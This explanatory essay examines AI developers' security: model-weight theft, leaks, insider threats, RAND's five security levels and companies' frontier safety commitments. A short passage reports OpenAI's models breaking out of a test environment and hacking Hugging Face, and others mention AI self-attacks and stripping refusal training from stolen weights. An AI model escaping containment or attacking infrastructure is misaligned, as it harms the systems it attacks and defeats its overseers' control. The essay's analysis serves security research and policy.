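# Weak Security at AI Developers as a Sign of Wider Danger

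## Why would anyone judge an AI project by its security?

The companies that train the most capable AI models hold things that criminals, rivals and spies want, and some guard them better than others. Regulators, investors and commentators sometimes treat weak security at such a company as a sign of wider problems, reasoning that people who leave their servers open probably cut corners elsewhere. Others worry about the weak security itself, and that concern calls for different evidence.

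### What there is to steal

Most of what a developer stands to lose is in the weights of its models. A current AI model is a large network of simple calculations, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly each calculation affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Training starts with weights that are close to random, runs examples through the network, and adjusts the weights each time to make the output slightly better. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

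Once a model is trained, its developer chooses whether to publish the weights. A closed-weight model stays on machines the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues stress that publication can't be undone, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but nobody can delete all the copies on private disks. The same is true if the weights leak onto the internet.

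When the Chinese company Moonshot published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the download was 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A file that size fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer it in about twenty minutes. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, still considers the size of such files helpful to defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a transfer of a few pages.

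A file this small can cost so much to produce because the money goes into finding the right numbers, much as a safe's combination might take weeks to find but fits on a scrap of paper. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The cost of a leading training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Even those figures leave out most of the work. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only some $500 million going to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Someone who copies the weights gets the benefit of all those experiments. The lessons from them, known as algorithmic insights, can leak separately,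 in a document or in an engineer's memory.

A thief who has copied a model's weights needs little else to use them. RAND lists two requirements. The first is computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The second is the architecture, the plan of the network that the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. An amateur would have to rent a server full of specialised chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but that is still far easier than training one.

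### Theft, leaks and sabotage

Ordinary theft is carried out by outsiders who break in. In October 2026 intruders used internal credentials of Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of those accounts. Investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Later that month attackers got in again through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Bengio and colleagues report that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, so the breach of "incomplete models" is closer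 to that feared event than most incidents on the public record.

A developer can leak its own code without being attacked. In March 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of its coding tool by uploading the original code to a public software library instead of only the finished version. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak included about 500,000 lines of code but no model weights.

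Another danger is the insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account over about a year, while setting up his own company in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026, according to the US Department of Justice, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The evidence at trial showed that Ding also meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Other people with access have leaked model weights. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers when a copy appeared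 online.

Sabotage, unlike theft, doesn't require taking anything from the developer. The saboteur changes the training data, the code or the weights, and the developer keeps using the altered model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites press accounts of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a training run by manipulating code. Few details are available, but if the accounts are right, even a very junior employee could do it. A developer's security posture includes all its working defences against both theft and sabotage, and a company may be good at one part and poor at another. For example, strong defences against outsiders do little to stop an intern from tampering with code.

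### The outsider's problem

Several kinds of outsiders have to judge an AI project. A regulator decides whether to demand an inspection. An investor decides whether to put money in. Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion when it told customers of its second breach. Another developer wonders whether it can risk slowing down to be careful when a rival may not. A foreign government wants to know whether the project threatens it.

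All of them would like to know the project's overall danger, meaning the harm to be expected from it by every route together: misuse by customers, accidents, theft, and the developer's losing control of its own models. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and overall danger can take the same form. If route *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and would do harm *h*ᵢ, then

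overall danger = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ + …

where the routes must not overlap, or the sum counts a stolen model that someone then misuses twice. Nobody can fill in these numbers with any confidence, including the developer. The formula is useful mostly for keeping track of which term an argument is about.

People who cannot observe something directly often look for a proxy, which is something they can observe that tends to go with it. A diner who cannot inspect a restaurant's kitchen might look at the washroom. Dirty taps there do not make the food unsafe, but the same manager is responsible for both rooms. Security has some appeal as a similar proxy for how carefully an AI company handles other risks. Security failures sometimes become public through court cases and notices to customers, whereas a skipped safety test may leave no trace. Security can also be graded, for example on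 the five levels that RAND has defined.

But outsiders also have trouble seeing how secure a company is, so for now those who use security as a proxy often have to guess. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety practices, points out that a company cannot simply demonstrate its level of security even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed, and protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance.

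### Three claims that travel together

In 2024 The Washington Times reported that investigators had found minimal security measures and "cavalier attitudes about safety" among AI professionals. The consultancy Gladstone AI had learned of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision, which raised the fear that they might one day be unable to restrain a model. A security official at one laboratory was reportedly unconcerned about Chinese spying. The account contains three separate claims, though readers can easily come away with a single impression of danger.

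One reason is that weak security is dangerous in itself, because a capable model can spread to people who would use it worse than its developer does. The essay *Situational Awareness* describes a model's weights as "a large file of numbers on a server" and concludes that a laboratory unable to protect them is building advanced AI for its country's adversaries. How much harm a stolen copy would add depends on what the model can do and what is already free to download. This reason barely applies to developers that publish their weights. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known frontier models from China are open-weight. The spread of those models depends on policy, not on their developers' security.

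Another claim, about control, is that a developer with poor defences may fail to contain its own models. In July 2026 OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. OpenAI (2026) identified the company as Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. Gekker and colleagues list the study of "AI self-attacks", in which a system attacks the infrastructure that runs it, among the most cost-effective work available. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a hypothetical case that combines spread and loss of control, in which a state or company steals a model able to improve itself, builds something far stronger from it, and loses control of the result. That case belongs under spread because the thief, not the developer, loses control.

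The remaining claim is that weak security is a symptom of general recklessness. A developer is reckless if it imposes grave risks on others that it knows about, or should know about, without taking proportionate precautions. Criminal lawyers often reserve the word for people who were aware of the risk and call the rest negligent, but outsiders can seldom find out what a company's managers knew, so the wider sense is more practical. A developer that took sensible precautions was not reckless, even if the outcome was bad.

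People often make this kind of inference after an incident. When Anthropic's source code leaked, Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Nolan that large companies usually have several checks before code reaches the public and that at Anthropic "it seems that the process wasn't in place". Anthropic replied that human error in packaging a release had caused the leak, and that nobody had bypassed the normal safeguards. Paz inferred the organisation's habits from one slip, which is a small example of the symptom claim. The exchange doesn't show whether he was right about that process, let alone how Anthropic tests its models.

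In terms of the formula, the spread claim says that weak security raises the term for theft, and the control claim says that it raises the term for loss of control. If either is true, better locks make the world safer. The symptom claim works differently. It leaves every term where it was and changes only what an outsider should believe about them. A reckless company that hired a good security firm to please its investors would have removed the sign and kept the recklessness. (It would also be harder to rob, which is worth something.)

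Larkfield, an invented company, has a model that can help a skilled chemist with dangerous syntheses. It spends months testing the model, pays outside experts to attack the safeguards, and twice postpones release on their advice. It stores the model's weights on rented machines whose defences would stop an ordinary criminal gang but probably not a state's intelligence service. Larkfield has told its regulator this and is building a better-protected data centre, which will take two years to finish. If a spy copies the weights tomorrow, the spy's government gets the model's help with chemistry without the safeguards, so the spread claim holds in full. But an investor who concluded from the rented machines that Larkfield rushes its safety tests would be wrong. A strict critic could still object that Larkfield should have waited for the data centre before training the model. Whether that objection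 is fair depends on how bad the theft would be, because precautions should be proportionate to the harm they prevent.

### Where people disagree

Most people agree that weak security is bad, but they disagree about what an outsider can reasonably conclude from it.

On the narrowest view, weak security is a hazard but is not evidence about the developer's character. Bengio and colleagues give poor cybersecurity as their example of a "risk factor", a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe, because it helps malicious people obtain and misuse a system.

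A second position is that weak security is too common to single out any developer. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that weights are worth protecting but grants that securing anything against sophisticated attackers is extremely hard, because they have many ways in and need to succeed only once. They can also be well funded, as with the Stuxnet cyberattack, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars. *Implications of the AI security gap* adds that strict procedures take a long time to establish, and that a security team imposing them overnight would be overwhelmed by complaints from colleagues who could no longer do their work. If even careful developers fall short for such reasons, weak security is little evidence that a developer is careless.

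Others think a developer's security is quite informative. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* points out that security, unlike alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), needs no new fundamental science. One could infer from this that if a developer neglects security, which people know how to achieve, there is some reason to doubt its diligence on alignment, which is still unsolved.

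One could also argue that how much weak security reveals about a company depends on the attacker. A top intelligence service could steal from nearly any company, so being vulnerable to one would be weaker evidence of poor management than leaving passwords where an amateur could find them.

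## How is a developer's security graded, and where do the leading ones stand?

No company can keep out every attacker, so a useful security grade has to specify which kind of attacker the company should be able to stop. The scale that companies and their critics cite most often comes from RAND's 2024 report. It runs from SL1 to SL5 (SL means "security level"), and each level is defined by the strongest kind of attack that the defences should stop.

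### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and four more had worked at such companies before. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half had therefore worked at AI companies, which helped RAND judge what is practical there, though current employees also have a stake in how demanding the grades are.

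With the experts' help, RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity". OC1 covers amateurs, along with experienced hackers who try the same attack on everybody. OC2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort or pick no particular target. OC3 covers criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which the most capable countries can run more than a hundred times a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that those countries give top priority. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes describe operations rather than attackers, so the same agency might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

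RAND then listed 38 ways someone might get at a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors, and sorted them into nine categories. Four of the categories are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, abusing stolen credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and going around the main defences, for instance through a forgotten copy on a less protected machine. The other five are eavesdropping and other unusual access to networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, the recruitment or coercion of staff, and attacks peculiar to AI, such as distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of the first. RAND kept an attack vector on the list if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. Without such evidence, it kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts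 testified to cases that aren't public.

The experts next judged how feasible each route is for each class, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is the rough chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic defences, allowing for the attacker's willingness to bear the cost and risk. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. Some experts gave only ranges or comments, so RAND used what it calls the "center of mass" of their opinions instead of a true average, and threw out any opinions that known cases contradicted.

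Since a score describes one operation, repeated attempts raise the danger. If an operation had a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. (The 5 per cent is only an illustration.)

From the scores RAND worked out where each protective measure belongs. Write *F*(*v*, *k*) for the feasibility of route *v* to an operation of class OC*k*. A measure that blocks route *v* then goes at

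security level = the lowest *k* for which *F*(*v*, *k*) is greater than 1.

If the experts had given some form of eavesdropping a score of 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, a score of 2 for OC4 and a score of 4 for OC5, shielding against it would belong at SL4, and a company aiming only for SL3 could do without it. Eight of the 38 routes actually follow this pattern. They are probably infeasible up to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5, and RAND suggests that many companies may not be considering them at all. Over several rounds with the experts, RAND also adjusted the levels to account for how measures interact and for the need to have a second defence when one fails.

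### The five levels

| Level | Operations it should stop | Some of the measures at that level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login; regular software updates; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | Storage of weights on servers only, never on laptops; a dedicated system for encryption keys; security reviews by outsiders |
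| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few central stores for weights; software that lets staff use a model without copying it; approval by more than one person for sensitive access; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model runs |
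| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who has access; software and hardware only from extremely reliable sources or made in-house |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND also wants two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces another. The number rises because the strongest attackers hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and any layer may contain one. RAND is more cautious about the top level, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" the attacks in question but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

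RAND defines each security level by the attacks a company can stop. The measures it lists for each level are a benchmark, an estimate of the least a company would need, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company might reach SL3 with different measures, or adopt every listed measure and still lose its weights to a criminal gang because it had configured something badly. No checklist can settle a company's level, so two competent people could grade the same company differently.

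The higher levels are much harder to reach. At SL1 a company gets much of its protection by renting machines from a modern cloud provider, and SL2 mostly requires applying well-known security practices everywhere. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. From SL3 upwards, security starts to interfere with research. At SL4 RAND wants a security team with the power to refuse compromises that other departments ask for, and it expects the company to sacrifice much more convenience and productivity. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

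### One weak point can set the level

Calder, a hypothetical developer, keeps its model weights in isolated storage. A capable team monitors network traffic day and night, and the outside specialists Calder hired to break in have failed for a year. But 300 researchers can read the weight files directly, because this speeds up experiments. Calder logs every access, as a company at SL2 should, but nothing prevents a researcher from copying the weights.

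A disgruntled employee belongs to OC3, and Calder couldn't stop one. The log would only help identify the thief afterwards. Calder is therefore at SL2, even though some of its network defences come from the list for SL4. More generally, RAND says that extra spending against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, because each can be a separate path to the weights.

The risk of theft rises with the number of people who have access to the weights. Suppose that each of them has a one in a thousand chance, in a given year, of stealing the weights or of being bribed or tricked into letting someone else in. With 300 such people, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. With 20 people it is about 2 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure for one person, and colleagues aren't independent of one another, but the comparison explains why RAND puts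 so much emphasis on cutting access. Broad access also helps outsiders, because a criminal group that takes over one researcher's account gets that researcher's access without having to break through the network.

Calder could close much of the gap without new buildings or exotic hardware. It could have researchers run their experiments through software that returns results but not files, and require a colleague's approval for any exception. Anthropic (2026), in the public log of changes to its safety policy, describes similar controls that it was planning in October 2024, many of which were already in place. Researchers would get tools that didn't give them direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed the weights would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and their access would be temporary. The plan also included fake model weights as bait for intruders.

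The grade "SL2" is arguably unfair to Calder, which would defeat most outsiders who attacked its network. RAND put insiders and criminal groups into one class because robust protection against either requires a comparable investment, but it concedes that the measures overlap only in part. Someone who saw only "SL2" therefore could not tell Calder from a company with mediocre defences everywhere, even though the two might have quite different managers.

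### Where the experts disagreed, and what the scale omits

RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about what attackers rated OC1 to OC3 can do. They differed widely on physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, recruiting staff, eavesdropping and the abilities of the strongest states, partly because the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on public attacks would therefore be too low, and RAND thinks it prudent to assume that its own scores may understate the threat.

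These disputes extend to the upper levels of the scale. The experts argued little about SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they disagreed over details. But some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Much of the spending on SL4 and SL5 would be wasted if the first group is right. It might also be wasted if the second group is right, at least against OC5, and governments would have to deter theft because companies could not prevent it. RAND's levels fall between these views, and the upper ones are best read as a compromise.

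The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. But almost all considered insiders a significant risk that deserves significant effort.

The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It excludes tampering, such as the poisoning of training data, and it doesn't apply to published weights. It also excludes harm that customers do through the access they pay for, although it counts distillation, which may use the same access. For state attackers, RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that tries to copy the weights in secret. If a company's own government were ready to use its intelligence services against it at home, the weights would be much harder to protect than the levels imply.

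### Know-how, and the attempt to reach SL5

A developer's methods can be worth as much to a rival as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these methods, with the same five classes of attacker, five separate levels for insights and 44 attack vectors. The paper illustrates their value with language models, where better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's worth of methods could in principle train an equally good model with about a third of the computing.

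Insights are harder to guard than weights, because an idea may fit into a few lines of code or a passing remark, and a company can't keep every copy of it on a few servers. The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, and staff often reveal insights unintentionally in conference talks or casual conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only what their work requires. For insights, it begins at the second level and grows stricter up to the fifth. At the top two levels, a company might need shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and limits on where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

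Those restrictions would change daily work at a research company far more than a locked server room does. A developer that thought its weights were the more likely target might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. People who say a company is "at SL3" nearly always mean its weights, so the rating is little guide to how easily an engineer could take documents, as Ding did at Google.

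Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the SL5 Task Force, a group of about forty people from across the industry that she leads with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology. In May 2025 the group aimed to give American AI companies the option of running at SL5 within three years, and sooner if possible. It calls this an option because a company may not want to pay for SL5 until it has a model that needs it, and by then it would be too late to start building.

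Thiergart doubts that the companies could simply copy the methods of government agencies. American security clearances take too long, a very large share of the companies' technical staff are foreign citizens, and few leading engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. She argues that the companies will have to make their systems radically simpler, because every extra component gives attackers something else to exploit. It was still unclear whether a model under SL5 protection could serve users at all.

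Some basic security components were still missing in July 2026. Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the tasks ahead for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. RAND had recommended specialised hardware of this kind two years earlier and had called confidential computing feasible in the near term. The top task in the 2026 ranking was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which suggests that the people consulted don't expect companies' defences to be enough on their own.

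### What the companies promise

Many leading developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous abilities in a model to the safeguards it must have. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found commitments to protect model weights in eleven. In most of the policies, the promised security rises with the model's abilities, so one company may promise several levels at once.

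Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers directly to RAND's levels. The April 2026 version recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ (SL2+) for models that could contribute to severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The "plus" stands for added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and tests that imitate advanced hacking groups. The previous version recommended SL2. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, and SL4 for one that could replace any of Google's own AI research teams at a similar cost.

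Google argues that biological and chemical weapons don't call for a higher security level, because the people who would gain most from a model's help with them have few resources and are unlikely to have an OC3 group's skill at stealing weights. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a more skilful thief wouldn't pass the weights on. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but judges that stronger security would sacrifice too much innovation when defenders can adapt.

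Google can depart from its own recommendations in several ways. It follows the goals of RAND's levels but not the lists of measures. It may accept weaker security if that matches what other developers apply to similar models, and it says the recommendation works only if the whole field adopts SL4. Google does not name a level it has reached, and says only that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended baseline. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new level but finds that the policy still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

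Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, and its ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. The two have similar aims. In the text METR quotes, Anthropic set out to protect its weights against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded from the standard only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. That month, it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. RAND's SL3 has no such exception, so a company could meet ASL-3 but not SL3.

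In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it treats as already in place. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry but does not commit to it. The recommendation covers models that could stand in for the world's few leading weapons experts and models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic argues that a developer that paused alone to build such defences would leave the lead to developers with weaker ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the older policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

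The recommendations have some force. If Anthropic had such a research-automating model, and clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it, it would delay development until it could make a strong case for safety along those lines. It has also started research projects on unconventional ways to resist the best-resourced attackers. Still, a reader of the policy can't count on Anthropic building SL4 protection by a given date, because that depends partly on what other companies do.

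OpenAI's security commitments depend on a model's capability and don't amount to a level on RAND's scale. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model with "High" capability must have safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. For High models, OpenAI promises security practices that include layered defences, access management and audits, but it doesn't name the class of attacker they should stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting models that companies use internally, finds the extra measures for Critical models vague or missing. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation in a second document, on how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union. In a statement about its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it had set out additional security controls in June 2025,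 when its models were approaching High capability in biology, and that it was applying the same principle again.

Meta sets security measures for three tiers of risk, which METR quoted in December 2025. For a "moderate" risk, security depends on how Meta plans to release the model, which makes sense for a company that has often published its weights. For a "high" risk, Meta restricts access to a core research team. For a "critical" risk, it restricts access to a small number of experts, with protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". A developer could satisfy that last condition with almost any level of security if better protection were expensive enough. METR also counts xAI among the eleven companies with commitments on weights. It notes that xAI relies more than most on numerical tests of how its models behave, but such tests don't measure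 how hard a model would be to steal.

The same number or label may mean different things in different companies' policies. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, has a "security level 2" that should make even a state-sponsored attacker highly unlikely to get a model's weights, which would be SL4 or higher on RAND's scale. Microsoft gives no number, but it promises to protect its high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is almost word for word RAND's definition of SL3.

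All of these are commitments on paper. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The criteria go well beyond security, and the scores measure only what a company has written down. What it does may differ, and outsiders have few ways to check.

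### What outsiders estimate

In her talk of 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were somewhere between finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4 and some were still "at a much lower security point". She said this was her own estimate and that no company states its level publicly. Because she works with the companies through the task force, her estimate is better informed than most, but it isn't based on an inspection. It may also be generous, since she said researchers at some developers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2.

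About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at broadly SL3, with some of Anthropic's controls closer to SL4. Anthropic's machines run only approved programs, which is an SL4 measure. The company also limits how fast data can leave its network, but it does so in the network rather than in the hardware, where RAND would want the limit at SL4. This estimate, too, is a judgement based on company publications and press reports.

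The two estimates rose from just under SL3 to SL3 in a year, but a difference of half a level could arise just because different people made them. The two people had different information and probably different ideas of how many gaps a company may have before it loses a level. Security may also have improved, and the controls at Anthropic are some evidence that it did.

The same essay describes recent lapses at Anthropic that seem inconsistent with a grade of SL3. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic was releasing only to selected users, through access it had given a contractor. A month earlier, a badly configured publishing system had revealed information about the model before Anthropic meant to announce it. The essay concludes that the company's baseline security is low. It is less clear how the lapses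 affect Anthropic's grade on RAND's scale, because as far as the essay reports, the intruders used the model but did not copy its weights. The scale would largely overlook carelessness at a company that protected its weights well. But RAND also expects a company at SL3 to hold its suppliers to its own standard of security, and the intruders got in through a contractor's access.

Hardly anyone believes that a developer could now withstand an OC5 operation, the strongest kind of attack. Thiergart said that the leading developers could not protect themselves if a state made them a priority target, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* does not expect SL3 defences to stop a state. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues wrote that such threats are more than any single company can handle. Because all developers are thought to share this weakness, it is limited evidence about any one of them.

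This is plausible given the resources of state attackers. RAND cites reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that North Korea has spent $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations. States also reuse the tools they develop, so an attack that would be very expensive for a criminal group may cost an intelligence agency little extra. According to RAND, Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

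## How much danger does a stolen or leaked model add?

A top intelligence service could probably steal the weights of any leading model today. The harm would depend on who gets the copy and how much better it is than the models anyone can download for free. In 2026 the best free models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, which limits how much danger most thefts could add. That limit may be weaker for hacking, one of the abilities that worry people most.

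### What a thief can do with the copy

The cost of running a stolen model wouldn't stop many thieves. Having a model write a hundred million words would cost under $700, based on RAND's 2024 estimate.

The developer's safeguards wouldn't delay the thief for long either. With a closed model, some of them are separate software running on the developer's machines, so someone who copies only the weights doesn't take them too. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute over open models, reports that Anthropic automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts.

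Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. The thief can reverse this by training the model further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. This costs far less than the original training, since the model has already learned the chemistry or programming and only its tendency to refuse has to change. Newsroom America reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to remove the safeguards from open models, and Hedlin (2026) agrees in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often do this easily. A stolen closed model would probably be no harder to alter, because the thief has everything a downloader of an open model has.

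A developer can't get a stolen copy of its model back. It can make stolen passwords useless by changing them, but it has no similar way to disable stolen weights. If it later finds that the model gives dangerously good advice about some poison, it can fix the version its customers use, but not the thief's copy. But the copy does lose value as free models catch up with it.

### States, criminals and rival developers

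An intelligence agency would be a very capable user of a stolen model, but it would probably keep the model to itself, because theTheft's victim is more likely to hear of it if many people have a copy. A private copy would let the agency use the model for hacking without revealing its activity to the company that runs the commercial service. The agency could also study the weights to find prompts that get past the safeguards in the public version.

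Criminals are more likely to sell what they steal. According to the Chinese-language news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the October attacks on Fireworks AI appear to be connected with "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into accounts and resell access to language models. Google's security researchers found that this can cost a victim up to $100,000 a day. A gang that had a model's weights could sell access to a version that refuses nothing, or threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. If it published them, everyone else who wanted to misuse the model would have it too. The gang itself might do far less harm with the model than its customers and imitators could.

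A rival developer would want to improve its own products. It could hardly sell the stolen model under its own name, since the victim might recognise it, but it could train a new model on as many of the stolen model's answers as it liked. It would also learn something about how the victim works, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The danger then depends on how carefully the rival tests what it builds.

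### Less time for safety work

Theft by a rival could also do harm even if nobody misuses the stolen copy. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one. It can spend three months testing its next model and still release first. If the careless developer steals enough to close the gap to one month, the careful one has to either cut its testing to a few weeks or let the careless one release first, and either way the public gets a poorly tested model.

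Anthropic's promise to delay a model that could automate AI research depends on clear evidence of a lead. If Anthropic discovered a theft, it would lose that evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of a similar loss, in which stolen methods "could compress years of AI progress" for an adversary, although they write about national and commercial advantage rather than safety tests.

The argument relies on assumptions that may not hold. A leading developer might use its six-month lead to sell more products and do no extra testing, so losing the lead would not reduce safety. The thief also gets only one model, without the staff, chips and data that will produce the next one, so the leader should pull ahead again unless its methods are also stolen or leaked. The worry is greatest for models that can do AI research themselves, because a stolen copy could help build its own successor. With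 an ordinary model, a rival would probably gain months rather than years.

### What thieves have taken so far

By 2024, RAND had counted two leaks, one certain and one arguable. They came from Meta and Mistral, which both give away many of their models. Meta published Llama 2, the successor to its leaked LLaMA model, less than five months after the leak. After that, anyone who did harm with the leaked copy could have done the same harm with Llama 2, a better model that Meta was giving away.

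Bengio and colleagues said that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed in the years before 2026. The breach at Fireworks makes it harder to say the same of 2026. In its first notice, on 7 October, Fireworks reported no sign that anyone had reached customers' models or data. According to 林, the company did not confirm until November, after the second intrusion, that intruders had accessed some customers' incomplete weights. This does not prove that the intruders copied the weights, and nothing suggests that the weights came from one of the leading closed models.

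Other thefts may have gone unreported, because a state that had stolen a model would keep quiet and the victim might not know. The public record is therefore less reliable as evidence about skilled thieves than about clumsy ones.

Courts have dealt mainly with insiders who took documents. The best-known case, against the Google engineer Linwei Ding, now looks less alarming than it did after the verdict. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that he was discussing a senior job at a Chinese start-up within weeks of the first thefts. Some of the files were chip designs meant to reduce Google's reliance on Nvidia. His lawyers replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

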